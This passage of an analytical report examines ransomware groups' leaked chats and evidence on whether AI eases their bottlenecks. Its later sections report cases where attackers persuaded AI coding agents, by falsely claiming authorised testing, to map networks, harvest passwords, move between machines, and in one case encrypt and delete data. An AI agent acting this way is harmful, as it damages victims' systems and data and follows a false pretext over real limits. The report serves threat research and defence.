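Published counts of the Conti messages range from about 60,000 to more than 200,000, and *From Conti to The Gentlemen* (Cardiet, 2026) gives both figures. Gray and colleagues counted 168,624 messages in Jabber and 88,110 in Rocket.Chat, or 256,734 in all. *Conti Inc* (Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, 2023) reports 168,711 messages in a translated copy of the Jabber logs. The counts therefore seem to differ mostly because only some include Rocket.Chat. The figure of 60,000 is too low for either system and may cover only one of the two files that held the Jabber logs.

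On 11 February 2025, a Telegram user called @ExploitWhispers published a year of Black Basta's chats. The leaker claimed that the group had crossed a line by attacking Russian banks. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* reports no sign of such attacks in the messages and suggests that the leaker could be an unhappy affiliate, a researcher or a competitor.

The LockBit leak shows how affiliates dealt with victims, but contains little of what LockBit's members said to each other. On 7 May 2025, someone replaced the gang's site with a message telling people not to commit crimes and a link to a copy of the database behind its affiliate panel. The database holds 208 negotiation chats, and according to *Inside LockBit*, the victim never wrote anything in many of them.

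The Gentlemen's chats leaked through a hosting company, which disclosed a break-in on 2 May 2026. Two days later the group admitted that part of its chat server had been compromised. A seller asked for $10,000 in bitcoin for the data, then gave it away on 8 May. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analyses 3,366 messages from the leak, 56% of them from a single account, zeta88.

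| Group | Period covered | Size | Main contents | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | June 2020 to February 2022 | 256,734 messages | Internal chats | Gray and colleagues |
| Black Basta | 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024 | 196,045 messages | Internal chats | Cardiet |
| LockBit | 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 | 75 user accounts, 208 negotiation chats | Affiliate panel database | *Inside LockBit* |
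| The Gentlemen | November 2025 to April 2026 | 3,366 messages in 22 rooms | Internal chats and screenshots | Ransom-ISAC |

The records appear to be genuine. Gray and colleagues found that Bitcoin addresses in the Conti chats had received money from known Conti ransom addresses, and The Gentlemen confirmed that a leaked password was real.

### How researchers read them

A quarter of a million messages are too many to read easily, so Ruellan and colleagues used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They combined each person's Jabber messages into one text, and the model produced five groups of words, which they named business, technical, management, malware, and customer service and problem-solving. On average, 44% of a person's text was about business or management and 32% was about technical matters or malware.

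The researchers concluded that 96% of Conti's members were "all-rounders", but this figure depends heavily on their definition of a specialist as someone who devoted at least 95% of their text to one topic. A coder whose text was 88% technical therefore counted as an all-rounder, while the two apparent bosses counted as specialists in business. The model also ignores context. Because it needs a reasonable amount of text, the researchers excluded 209 of the 346 people in the logs for having written fewer than 100 useful words.

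Gray and colleagues labelled the messages by hand. A researcher read the ten messages before and after each of 666 Bitcoin addresses and recorded what the address was for, such as salary or expenses. Three people then independently labelled the same 100 posts. Their agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. To identify people's roles, the team focused on the 50 people with the most contacts. This worked well for managers, but affiliates and developers often wrote too little for the team to tell what they did.

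Payment tracing can fill some of the gaps in leaked chats. Conti negotiated with victims through a separate portal, so ransom addresses rarely came up in its chats. The addresses that did appear had received $3.4 million in ransoms and $31.2 million in pay and expenses, which on their own would suggest that Conti was losing money.

Gray and colleagues traced payments backwards through Bitcoin's public ledger. They looked for payments that came almost entirely from a reputable exchange or from one large unidentified cluster of addresses. The recipient also had to have split the money by a round percentage, as a gang and its affiliate might. They found 75 likely ransoms worth $83.9 million, some paid to Conti's predecessor, Ryuk. But only 17 of the 32 confirmed Conti ransom addresses showed such a split, so the method could miss nearly half of the payments. The researchers' total for Conti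 was $77.9 million, while the tracing company Chainalysis had found $180 million for 2021 alone.

Tracing also helps researchers avoid misreading a database. LockBit's leaked database contained 59,975 Bitcoin addresses, but only 19 had ever received money. Bitcoin tracing cannot follow payments in Monero, a more private currency. Some LockBit affiliates offered a discount of about 20% for paying in Monero.

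*Inside LockBit* used a language model to help interpret the negotiations. Software sorted the attackers' messages from 51 chats into 24 groups by similarity of meaning. The language model then suggested a label for each group, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The groups overlapped considerably, scoring 0.12 for separation on a scale where 1 is best. The analysis also left out the victims' messages, so it could not show what persuaded anyone to pay.

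The researchers set aside four of the message groups as mixed or unusual, including one with messages in Russian. Reading the Russian conversations separately showed that LockBit's administrator offered free decryption when affiliates had hit Russian victims, a detail the sorting would have hidden. Automated methods are good at finding routines, but a rare exception like this one may reveal more about how a gang works.

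### Signs of a bottleneck

Chats are most useful for finding a bottleneck when they show people waiting. In April 2024, Black Basta's leader said the group had needed a year to replace a program for installing malware after a takedown, because the new coder was not as good as the old one. The delay suggests that good coders were scarce. However, that explanation is only the leader's opinion of an employee, and Trellix also found the group renting similar programs from other criminals. If those worked well enough, the delay may have added to Black Basta's rental costs without reducing the number of attacks.

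Prices also need careful interpretation. One supplier's asking price for a year's exclusive use of such a program was $1 million, while Black Basta paid about $4,000 a month for another. The supplier may have been seeking compensation for lost customers, so the $1 million isn't necessarily a sign of extreme scarcity. It works out to about $36,000 for each of the 28 subscribers the supplier would lose for the year, which is less than a year's rent for the other program.

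Job advertisements linked to Conti in 2021 show which workers the group wanted more of, but not which were scarce, because a growing business hires for many jobs at once and also has to replace people who leave. In November, a Conti recruiter advertised for people who could work inside networks, people who already controlled infected company computers, and people who could write convincing malicious emails. Accounts linked to Conti also advertised for programmers, analysts and web designers that year.

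The evidence can also conflict. The Gentlemen claimed to have 969 working logins ready for attacks, more than twice the roughly 400 victims they had publicly named. Ransom-ISAC warns that the number is unverified and may be a boast. But in February 2026, one member complained that his people were "dreaming of accesses", which suggests a shortage. The claim and the complaint could both be true if most of the logins led to unattractive victims, or if the people who had them did not share them. The group would then lack good targets, or someone to hand out the logins.

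How often members discuss a task is much weaker evidence that the task limits the group. Almost everyone at Conti discussed management in their messages, but this doesn't show that management was the bottleneck. Paying a large staff produces many messages every payday, even if the group has the money and paying people is easy. The Jabber logs probably contain a disproportionate number of these messages, because staff used Jabber to ask for their pay. In contrast, a single trusted launderer could delay the proceeds of every ransom while writing only a few messages a month.

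Duplicate messages can also inflate raw counts. When a Conti manager sent one announcement to 50 people, the logs recorded 50 messages. Ruellan and colleagues removed these copies, but a simple word count would include them.

### What the leaks leave out

Researchers do not always have the whole leak. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) is based on 44.4 megabytes of data, less than 0.3% of the 16.22 gigabytes shown in the seller's screenshot. Ransom-ISAC lists the group's chat rooms for choosing targets and sharing tools as missing, but Check Point Research describes conversations in them. The two teams may have worked from different parts of the leak.

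Ransom-ISAC identified 66 victims in the chats and calls this about 16% of the group's known victims. But only eight of the 66 match victims the group has publicly claimed, so the chats cover about 2% of those claimed victims. Some of the other 58 may have paid to stay off the leak site. In other cases the attackers may never have finished the attack, since the weakest identifications rest on little more than the name of a network device.

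The Conti Jabber logs have a gap from 16 November 2020 to 29 January 2021. Ruellan and colleagues suggest that the leaker may have removed incriminating or sensitive messages. Gray and colleagues cite earlier checks that matched gaps in the logs to police disruptions of the gang. If messages were removed, researchers are missing evidence of normal work, whereas a gap caused by disruption may mean there was less work to record.

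A leaker's motives can affect what becomes public even if every message is real. The person selling The Gentlemen's data had a reason to choose dramatic samples. Someone trying to embarrass a gang might prefer messages about hospitals or the Russian state to discussions of invoices.

Translation can change the meaning of a number. The Gentlemen's administrator wrote of having put "about 800" through cash-outs, without saying 800 of what. Ransom-ISAC reads this as 800 bitcoin, worth around $80 million, but says the figure may be exaggerated. Check Point Research reads it as about 800 transactions, which could add up to far less. Slang and machine translation often cause such problems, but these two teams could have disagreed even if both had translated the message correctly.

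People also write less about tasks that go smoothly. An affiliate who gets into a network without trouble has no reason to ask for help. Black Basta's staff shared offices in Moscow, where they could solve problems in person. A stage may therefore rarely appear in the chats because it is easy, or because the people working on it talk face to face.

Finally, most groups have never had a leak like these, and the three leaks of internal chats come from groups that seem to be related. Trellix calls Black Basta a rebrand of Conti, and Ransom-ISAC believes with moderate to high confidence that The Gentlemen grew out of Black Basta. If so, the leaks cover a single lineage at three points in time and may be weak evidence about groups with different origins.

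### The disputed role of hastalamuerte

The Gentlemen's members often mention someone called hastalamuerte, who has no account under that name in the leaked rooms. KELA thinks this person is probably an initial access broker, because other members wait for hastalamuerte to provide or choose targets. Check Point Research thinks hastalamuerte is very likely the same person as zeta88, the administrator.

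Check Point's firmest evidence is a contact ID that appears on the leak site, in recruitment posts and on the administrator's profile. The ID helps to show that zeta88 runs the service, which KELA also believes, but not that zeta88 is hastalamuerte. Check Point bases that identification on how often affiliates mention the name hastalamuerte and on messages that zeta88 seems to have copied or adapted from hastalamuerte. In one message that Ransom-ISAC describes, zeta88 pasted a victim's login details with hastalamuerte's name attached. zeta88 may have been copying text between their own accounts or passing on details supplied by a broker.

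Evidence from outside the chats supports a closer connection. Ransom-ISAC cites earlier reports that hastalamuerte publicly accused Qilin, a rival ransomware service, of withholding $48,000 in July 2025, and then launched The Gentlemen. It concludes that hastalamuerte and zeta88 are either one person or two people working closely together. KELA's observation also fits, because Check Point found that zeta88 chose targets and assigned them to small teams, and one person could both run the service and supply access. A single person or a close partnership seems more likely than an outside broker, but the messages are not conclusive.

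Hastalamuerte's role affects how to interpret the affiliates' waiting. If hastalamuerte was a broker, affiliates may have been short of networks to enter, and an AI system that found more ways in could have helped them. If hastalamuerte was the administrator, affiliates may have been waiting for a busy boss to hand out work. More logins would then have added to the backlog, and an AI system that sorted targets might have helped more than one that found ways in.

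### AI in the chats

Mentions of AI increased from one set of chats to the next. According to Cardiet, AI does not appear in the Conti chats, which end nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Black Basta's leader bought ChatGPT accounts and shared them with staff, who used them for writing, coding and collecting victims' contact details. Cardiet calls this daily use, though Trellix documents individual cases without saying how often they occurred. At least some members of The Gentlemen used AI in their ordinary work. One of them, zeta88, used it for coding, recommended it for drafting negotiation messages, and told affiliates to look things up with it before asking in the chat. But using a privately run model to sort stolen data seems to have remained an idea, and one member complained that the AI's advice was useless. Many legitimate businesses adopted the same tools over the same period,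 so the increase is weak evidence that AI eased a bottleneck.

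## Getting into victims' networks

Attackers get into company networks by using stolen login details, buying access from a broker, or exploiting known flaws in devices that anyone online can reach, such as firewalls and the servers staff use to log in from home. Brokers also rely on stolen logins and software flaws, so buying access mainly changes who carries out the break-in.

A group can switch between these sources, so entry limits the group only if the sources combined supply fewer suitable networks than its affiliates have time to attack.

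### The case that entry is plentiful

*Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that access to victims does not limit the ransomware business, because so many organisations have weak security that the supply of possible victims is effectively unlimited. Lyne and MacColl therefore doubt that AI systems that find software flaws will lead to many more ransomware victims.

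Their main example is Cl0p, a ransomware group that in 2023 exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program companies use to transfer files. The group compromised data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. Lyne and MacColl write that there were indications it had trouble managing so many, but they do not say what the indications were. The invented group in the earlier table, which could negotiate with 25 victims a month, would need more than three years to negotiate with a thousand.

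MOVEit is weaker evidence about ordinary attacks, because Cl0p took files directly from the transfer servers and did not have to spend days working through each victim's network. The case shows that a group can have more victims than it can handle, but not that groups usually do. A group with too many victims may also earn more than before, since it can concentrate on those most likely to pay.

In leaked chats, members of the ransomware group Black Basta mentioned 62 publicly catalogued software flaws (CVEs). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, lists 53 of them as exploited in real attacks, according to Garrity's *Exposing CVEs from Black Bastas' Chats*. The group generally preferred known weaknesses, often ones for which attack code already existed. It considered buying attack code from outsiders several times but was hesitant, so it probably wasn't desperate for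 new ways into networks.

The figure of 53 doesn't show how many flaws Black Basta used. As Garrity points out, the group could mention a flaw without using it, and many of the older flaws came up in a list of the most widely exploited ones of 2022. VulnCheck also made the comparison in 2025, months after the last leaked message, so attackers may have begun exploiting some of the flaws after Black Basta discussed them.

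Still, a group that could rely on known flaws was probably not held back by a shortage of new ones. Its members sometimes discussed a flaw within days of its announcement, so the baseline for measuring AI's effect should include some of the speed that people now associate with AI.

### The market for access

The way brokers charge is weak evidence that access to victims' networks is fairly easy to get. The broker in the invented attack took a flat fee, whereas someone who controlled the scarcest part of the business could demand a share of the ransom. But a flat fee also protects the broker if the victim refuses to pay, so brokers might prefer one even if access were scarce.

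Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, expects AI to disrupt the market for access to victims' networks. He said in a Dublin talk in November 2026 that AI tools let attackers find and exploit weaknesses so quickly that every vulnerable system on the internet will be compromised (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). An affiliate with such a tool has less reason to pay a broker, so purchased access loses value. McArdle expects brokers to adapt by selling privilege escalation, which means gaining greater rights inside a network, such as an administrator's.

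This is a forecast for 2027. McArdle also said that the overall process of a ransomware attack, including the use of brokers, had not changed so far.

The forecast conflicts with Lyne and MacColl's argument less than it seems to. If affiliates already have more logins than they can use, cheaper logins save them money without leading to more attacks. And if brokers can still charge for administrator rights after basic access becomes cheap, the scarce skill is probably the one attackers need once they are inside.

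The two sides differ more clearly on newcomers. McArdle expects easier attacks to increase the number of ransomware groups. Easier entry into networks could help people who have no contacts among brokers, but they would still have to manage every later stage.

The price of access could eventually be used to test McArdle's forecast. A fall might mean that AI had made access abundant, but it might also mean that affiliates had less to spend because fewer victims were paying ransoms.

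### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

People have been finding more flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, whose 2026 count was slightly lower, had recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

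If the number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Other counts suggest a smaller rise. Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in the news article *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's.

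All of these counts may rise later, because exploitation is often discovered months after a flaw is published. The median delay was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers may be getting faster, but part of the fall could come from rapid growth in the number of recent flaws, which tends to make exploited flaws newer even if attackers work at the same speed. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, a number VulnCheck describes as steady.

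Poireault also reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis for VulnCheck, concluded that frontier AI was for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. However, the comparison largely misses flaws that criminals found with AI, because criminals have no reason to report how they found them.

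Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to fast, targeted use of dangerous flaws rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones. In one case, a security company's AI agent discovered a flaw, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement. Five more followed within a week. Greig quotes the researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to study published fixes than to search for new flaws.

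Attackers still have to turn a published flaw into a working attack. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck staff review attack code posted online. By mid-August they had reviewed more than 17,800 examples and write-ups, already 87% of the 2025 total. AI is increasing the volume, but fake AI-written attacks now commonly appear after a prominent flaw is announced, and reviewers most often reject submissions because they contain no attack code.

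The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of break-ins. Cl0p used one flaw to reach over a thousand victims, while an attacker might use another to reach only one. The figures also cover spies and other criminals, not just ransomware groups. By most counts, exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery, but we can't tell from these figures whether affiliates have more networks to choose from.

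### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, provided a more direct test of what happens when AI helps expose a very common weakness. Researchers had found several bugs in 2024 that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how another team used AI to develop working attacks in 2026. The maintainers arranged for the biggest web hosts to get fixes before the public release on 21 October.

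Attackers started trying to exploit PHP2Shell immediately. By the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. On 26 October there was still no mass exploitation. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but had set up the decoys to favour the attackers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

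There were few break-ins even though many machines were vulnerable. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the fixes two weeks after they came out. At least in those first weeks, a server could be online and vulnerable without being compromised, which counts against the broadest version of McArdle's claim.

Expecting the next flaw to turn out the same way would be risky. Whittaker thinks luck played a part, because these two flaws were hard to exploit, and credits the early fixes with preventing many break-ins. SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished attack that works on ordinary servers. Skilled people could therefore overcome the difficulty, and a criminal group with similar ability might have got much further than the attackers did in October.

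### Phishing and phone calls

Attackers can also get a login by tricking an employee into revealing it, often by email, which is called phishing, or by phone. AI can write fluent messages in many languages at almost no cost. Conti had tried to hire people with this skill. In their chats, Black Basta's members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, which the RUSI commentary describes as one of the group's mundane uses of AI. The chats are evidence of the group's interest in using AI this way, but they don't show that more employees fell for its emails.

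Calls take more work than emails because someone has to talk with the employee throughout each one. An AI system with a convincing voice could save attackers more time on calls than on emails. This inference is based on how the work is done and doesn't show how often such calls succeed. The gain would be smaller for a group that already has fluent callers.

How much better deception helps a ransomware group depends on whether the group needs a particular victim. Suppose one phishing email in a thousand produces a login, and AI raises that to five in a thousand. A group that sends 10,000 emails to many different companies would get 50 logins instead of ten. If it has time for only ten attacks a month, the extra 40 logins are of little use.

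Now suppose the same group wants to get into one company with 200 employees and emails each of them once. If the employees respond independently, the chance of getting at least one login rises from 18% to 63%. These numbers are invented, and real employees warn each other, but the same improvement helps attackers far more if they cannot move on to another company.

### Any victim or a chosen one

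Garrity found that Black Basta preferred companies with high revenue to a large number of random victims, and that its members thought attacking a few prominent targets would bring in more money than attacking many small ones. Its choice of target often depended on whether it had a way in. A group can therefore have plenty of logins and still lack access to the companies it most wants to attack, as may have happened to The Gentlemen.

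An attack that used the PHP flaws also shows that only a few break-ins may reach the targets that matter most to the attackers. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream attributed the attack to a suspected Chinese group, not a ransomware gang. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them down to 240. They broke into 24, but on 22 they only left themselves a way to return. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

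To get that far, the attackers used code that they had apparently developed independently and adapted to one type of firewall. Dream also found signs that they had used AI models. If AI makes such tailoring easy, it could help ransomware groups reach victims they now have to pass over, which is the target uplift that Murray and colleagues describe.

Rich companies are not always well defended, and one neglected device may be enough to let an attacker in. But when a company fixes known flaws promptly, attackers have little time to use each one. Faster exploitation matters most against these companies, because companies that fix flaws slowly are already exposed. For example, a company that installs fixes within a week is safe from attackers who need a month to exploit a new flaw, but not from those who need four days.

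## Working inside a victim's network

An attacker who has just entered a company's network usually controls one employee's account or one device, which is not enough to lock the company's files or copy most of its records. The attacker first has to find out what machines the company has, which accounts control them, and where it keeps its valuable data and backups.

Most companies manage their staff accounts and computers through a central system, and an attacker with administrator rights over that system can reach almost everything. Getting those rights takes skill because every company's network is set up a little differently, so the attacker has to interpret each result before deciding what to try next. A clumsy attempt can also alert the security team. An affiliate may spend days on this and then has to start again with the next victim.

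The programs for this work are easy to get because many of them are already on the victim's computers. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) cites an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, in which 84% of the most severe attacks involved software already on the victim's computers. A group needs someone who knows how to use these programs and can make sense of the errors. Language models can do a lot of this, so this stage is a natural place to look for uplift.

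### Are skilled intruders scarce?

The best sign that experienced attackers are scarce is what ransomware services pay them. *Who Runs the Ransomware Group 'The Gentlemen?'* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Check Point researchers who believe that The Gentlemen is drawing experienced attackers away from rival services by paying them 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 80%. A service that halves its own share to attract experienced people probably has trouble finding them.

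However, some experienced affiliates have their own supply of logins, and a ransomware service might be paying for those as well as for skill. BlackCat also offered affiliates up to 90% of each ransom, so generous terms are not new.

Other evidence suggests that a few skilled people can do a lot of work. Krebs also reports Check Point's finding that The Gentlemen encrypt entire networks within hours of getting in. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, reconstructed the work of one affiliate of the Aurora (or Aur0ra) group from files the affiliate had left exposed on the internet. Between April and July 2026, the affiliate compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, or at least five a month. At 17 of them, they gained control of the central system or at least hands-on access to machines.

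Only four of the affiliate's victims had appeared on Aurora's leak site when CloudSEK published its findings in August. Leak sites omit many victims, but the affiliate may also have compromised more networks than they could turn into extortion cases. If so, something after the intrusion was limiting their income, and an agent that broke into networks faster would not have helped much.

A shortage of skilled attackers may therefore well be what limits some groups, though this has not been established. If it is, an AI agent could let one experienced attacker handle more victims, or let a less capable attacker succeed. But attackers might not use the time it saves them to carry out more attacks.

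### Agents under supervision

The Aur0ra case is the strongest evidence that agents can do this work in real ransomware attacks. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes records that the security company Sophos recovered from an AI coding assistant in late August. The attackers gave the agents stolen logins, targets and goals, and claimed the work was authorised testing. The agents then mapped the networks, looked for more passwords and moved from machine to machine with little further input.

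In some networks, the agents gained management rights over the central system, and Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its leak site. People still broke in and deployed the ransomware, but the agents did much of the skilled work in between. A group short of experienced affiliates would most like to automate that part.

The people directing the agents seem to have been experienced. One of them told an agent to abandon an approach that was likely to attract attention and find a quieter one, which a beginner might not have known to do. Sophos also believes that the group used AI to test its tools against security software, which belongs under software development.

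The three named victims are all successes, so they can't be used to calculate an agent's success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that a separate study by Gambit Security found the agent did not always achieve its stated objectives. Gambit examined ten victims whom Aurora attackers had targeted with an agent's help between 8 April and 26 May. A failed attempt barely sets the attacker back if the agent can try something else a minute later, unless the failure alerts the victim.

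Markovic notes that Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same open directory, but they seem to date the AI use differently. CloudSEK places the affiliate's use of the assistant for planning in the final weeks of a record that runs to July. CloudSEK may mean only the long planning sessions, and simpler uses may have started earlier. If the affiliate started using AI late, it had already compromised most of those 20 organisations without AI, and their number would be better evidence of the affiliate's own skill than of what AI contributed.

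In the 3AM case, which Bitdefender published in November 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware group broke into a network of schools in the UK, then connected separately managed parts of it to reach other schools. Investigators never saw an AI model, but Baciu infers from the attacker's behaviour that an agent did some of this.

The main evidence is timing. After a failure, the attacker tried again in 40 to 101 seconds, whether the new attempt changed one detail or was a complete rewrite. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which Baciu reads as a person choosing the next step and a model handling the retries. The attacker's code also came in numbered revisions and contained a mistake typical of writing from memory instead of checking the manual.

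This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a small sample of nine retries. Bitdefender could not rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network. That possibility matters a lot for the bottleneck, because someone who has to copy every instruction cannot work on another victim in the meantime.

### An agent that could not collect a ransom

The security company Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to an attacker whose agent seems to have needed much less supervision. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered through a server with a known flaw, searched it for passwords and went on to a second server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

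The evidence for an agent is better here than in the 3AM case. Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When an account it had created did not work, the agent found the cause and issued a fix within 31 seconds. It also responded to text on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

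Clark's "end to end" claim is disputed. Lyne and MacColl argue in their RUSI commentary that a person chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* also reports that the agent did not accomplish every step. Even by Clark's account, a person may have been involved, since Sysdig never found out where the login for the second server came from and could not see the agent's instructions. But one correction came within 31 seconds, which left little time for anyone to approve it. Most likely, a person set up the attack and the agent carried out most of what followed.

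The attack was destructive but badly designed for making money. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The ransom note claimed stronger encryption than the agent had probably used. The agent's code also described the deleted data as backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Clark could not tell whether the attacker controls the payment address. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to an active wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and that wallet may be the attacker's.

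The JADEPUFFER case suggests that destroying data on a neglected server may now take little skill. Clark draws a broader conclusion, that running ransomware now takes only the skill needed to run an agent. But this agent attacked two internet-exposed machines through familiar weaknesses and did not have to work its way through a company's whole network. An experienced extortionist would probably have made sure that the key was safe, but nobody knows how skilled JADEPUFFER's operator was. The attack is therefore weak evidence that beginners can now succeed, and it does not show that they can get paid.

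A mistake during encryption can cost a group the entire ransom, which may be one reason why Aur0ra's members kept that step for themselves.

### Handling many victims at once

The latest case, from the end of November 2026, involves an affiliate of Rhysida, another ransomware service. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises what CloudSEK found on a server the affiliate had left open. The agent gathered information, helped with tools and carried work over from one session to the next. A person chose the targets and had to approve sensitive actions, including any test of a stolen login.

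The affiliate kept a separate folder for each victim, with notes on the task, the known facts and the progress so far. A new agent session could read the notes and continue. An attacker working on a dozen companies has to keep track of what they have tried at each one, and notes like these leave them much less to remember. This case is therefore more relevant to how many victims one person can handle than a case where an agent only does a single task quickly.

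Most of what the affiliate tried failed. A search of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed break-in, and repeated password guessing produced no working session. These were attempts to get in, so their failure isn't evidence of how well the agent worked inside a network. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* (2026), every confirmed way in came from leaked passwords, default passwords or unpatched software. IntelFusions concludes that the agent mainly made it easier to pursue all of these routes at once.

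The number of people involved is also uncertain. Another security company, Hunt.io, had attributed overlapping infrastructure to a Chinese-speaking crew using tools by Russian authors. CloudSEK attributes it to a Russian-speaking Rhysida affiliate because the server held notes in Russian and copies of Rhysida's ransomware. CloudSEK's explanation accounts for more of the files, but if several people shared the server, its list of victims would overstate what one person can do with an agent.

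Affiliates of at least two other services, INC and The Gentlemen, have worked this way. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an AI-driven system that they ran for break-ins. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the evidence came from seven exposed servers, which also held stolen logins and 46 copies of encryption software. The 8,257 exposed messages show heavy use of AI but not necessarily success, because an agent can produce hundreds of messages while failing at one task.

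The clearest evidence that one operation can attack many companies at once comes from card theft. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal who used three AI agent systems to attack online shops with almost no supervision. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator started 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree, at about $25 per target. Successful break-ins usually took less than a day. Part of this account relies on the agents' own logs, but Gambit, where Sela works, also found stolen data and independently confirmed that some of the websites had been compromised.

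A human affiliate could hardly start 105 attacks in six days. However, a card thief can make money from a single website without controlling a whole company or bargaining with it. The agents also destroyed data in some of the break-ins while cleaning up after themselves. That may not matter to a card thief, but a ransomware group that accidentally destroys the only copy of a victim's files can no longer charge for restoring them, only for not leaking stolen data.

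ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, reports that a Chinese-backed group's AI agents carried out 80–90% of each operation, while people stepped in at four to six decision points. If those percentages were shares of working time, the same people could handle five to ten times as many victims. That is probably an upper limit, because the remaining decisions may be the hardest and people lose time switching between victims.

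### How to tell the effects apart

Lyne and MacColl expect few criminals to adopt agents widely unless their existing methods become much less profitable. Nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment, so that condition may be closer to being met than it sounds. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA*, observes that a growing number of ransomware brands have affiliates who use AI to conduct attacks. But it is hard to tell from adoption alone whether agents increase the number of victims or only make the work more convenient.

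The possible effects should leave different traces:

| Main effect of agents | Victims per attacker | Experience of successful attackers | Attacker's own hours per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced attackers handle more victims | Rises | Stays high | Falls |
| Weaker attackers succeed | Changes little | Falls | May stay high |
| Attackers save time but do not use it for more attacks | Stays the same | Stays high | Falls |

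Faster attacks alone therefore don't show that agents have eased the bottleneck. Sophos (2026) reported in July that AI's most immediate effect on cybercrime was speed, and that attackers still needed to get in, move through the network and take data out. This is consistent with attackers using the time saved to take on more victims, but also with them just finishing early.

Working faster can also raise an affiliate's income without more attempted attacks, because more of them succeed. Suppose a company's security team needs six hours to notice and stop an intruder. An affiliate who needs ten hours to finish the attack fails, but one whose AI agent cuts the work to five hours succeeds. To detect this effect, researchers would need to know how many attacks the victims stopped, and criminals rarely publish their failed attacks.

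The most useful record would cover the same affiliates before and after they started using agents. A leaked affiliate panel, such as LockBit's, could show whether individual accounts began to handle more victims at a time. The Aurora directory comes close to this for one person, but its usefulness depends on establishing when that person started using AI. Records of the attacker's working hours would also help. If several intrusions advanced overnight while the operator was away, the agents would be adding capacity rather than only assisting the operator.

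Evidence about weaker attackers is harder to get because criminals change names, and a new nickname may belong to a veteran. The terms that ransomware services offer affiliates could be an indirect test. If agents let beginners do the work of experienced intruders, services would have less reason to let affiliates keep 80% or 90% of each ransom, and they might stop asking applicants for proof of experience. The Gentlemen's terms so far suggest this hasn't happened, though even if it had, a service might keep paying well for affiliates who bring good logins or reliably collect ransoms.

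For now, the cases best support the idea that agents can extend what capable attackers do. Aur0ra's operators knew how to correct their agents, and the Rhysida affiliate built their own software for controlling compromised machines. But most of these cases were discovered because someone left a server open, so they may over-represent careless attackers. More careful attackers could be getting better results from agents, or could have decided that agents leave too many records.

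## Writing and maintaining the software

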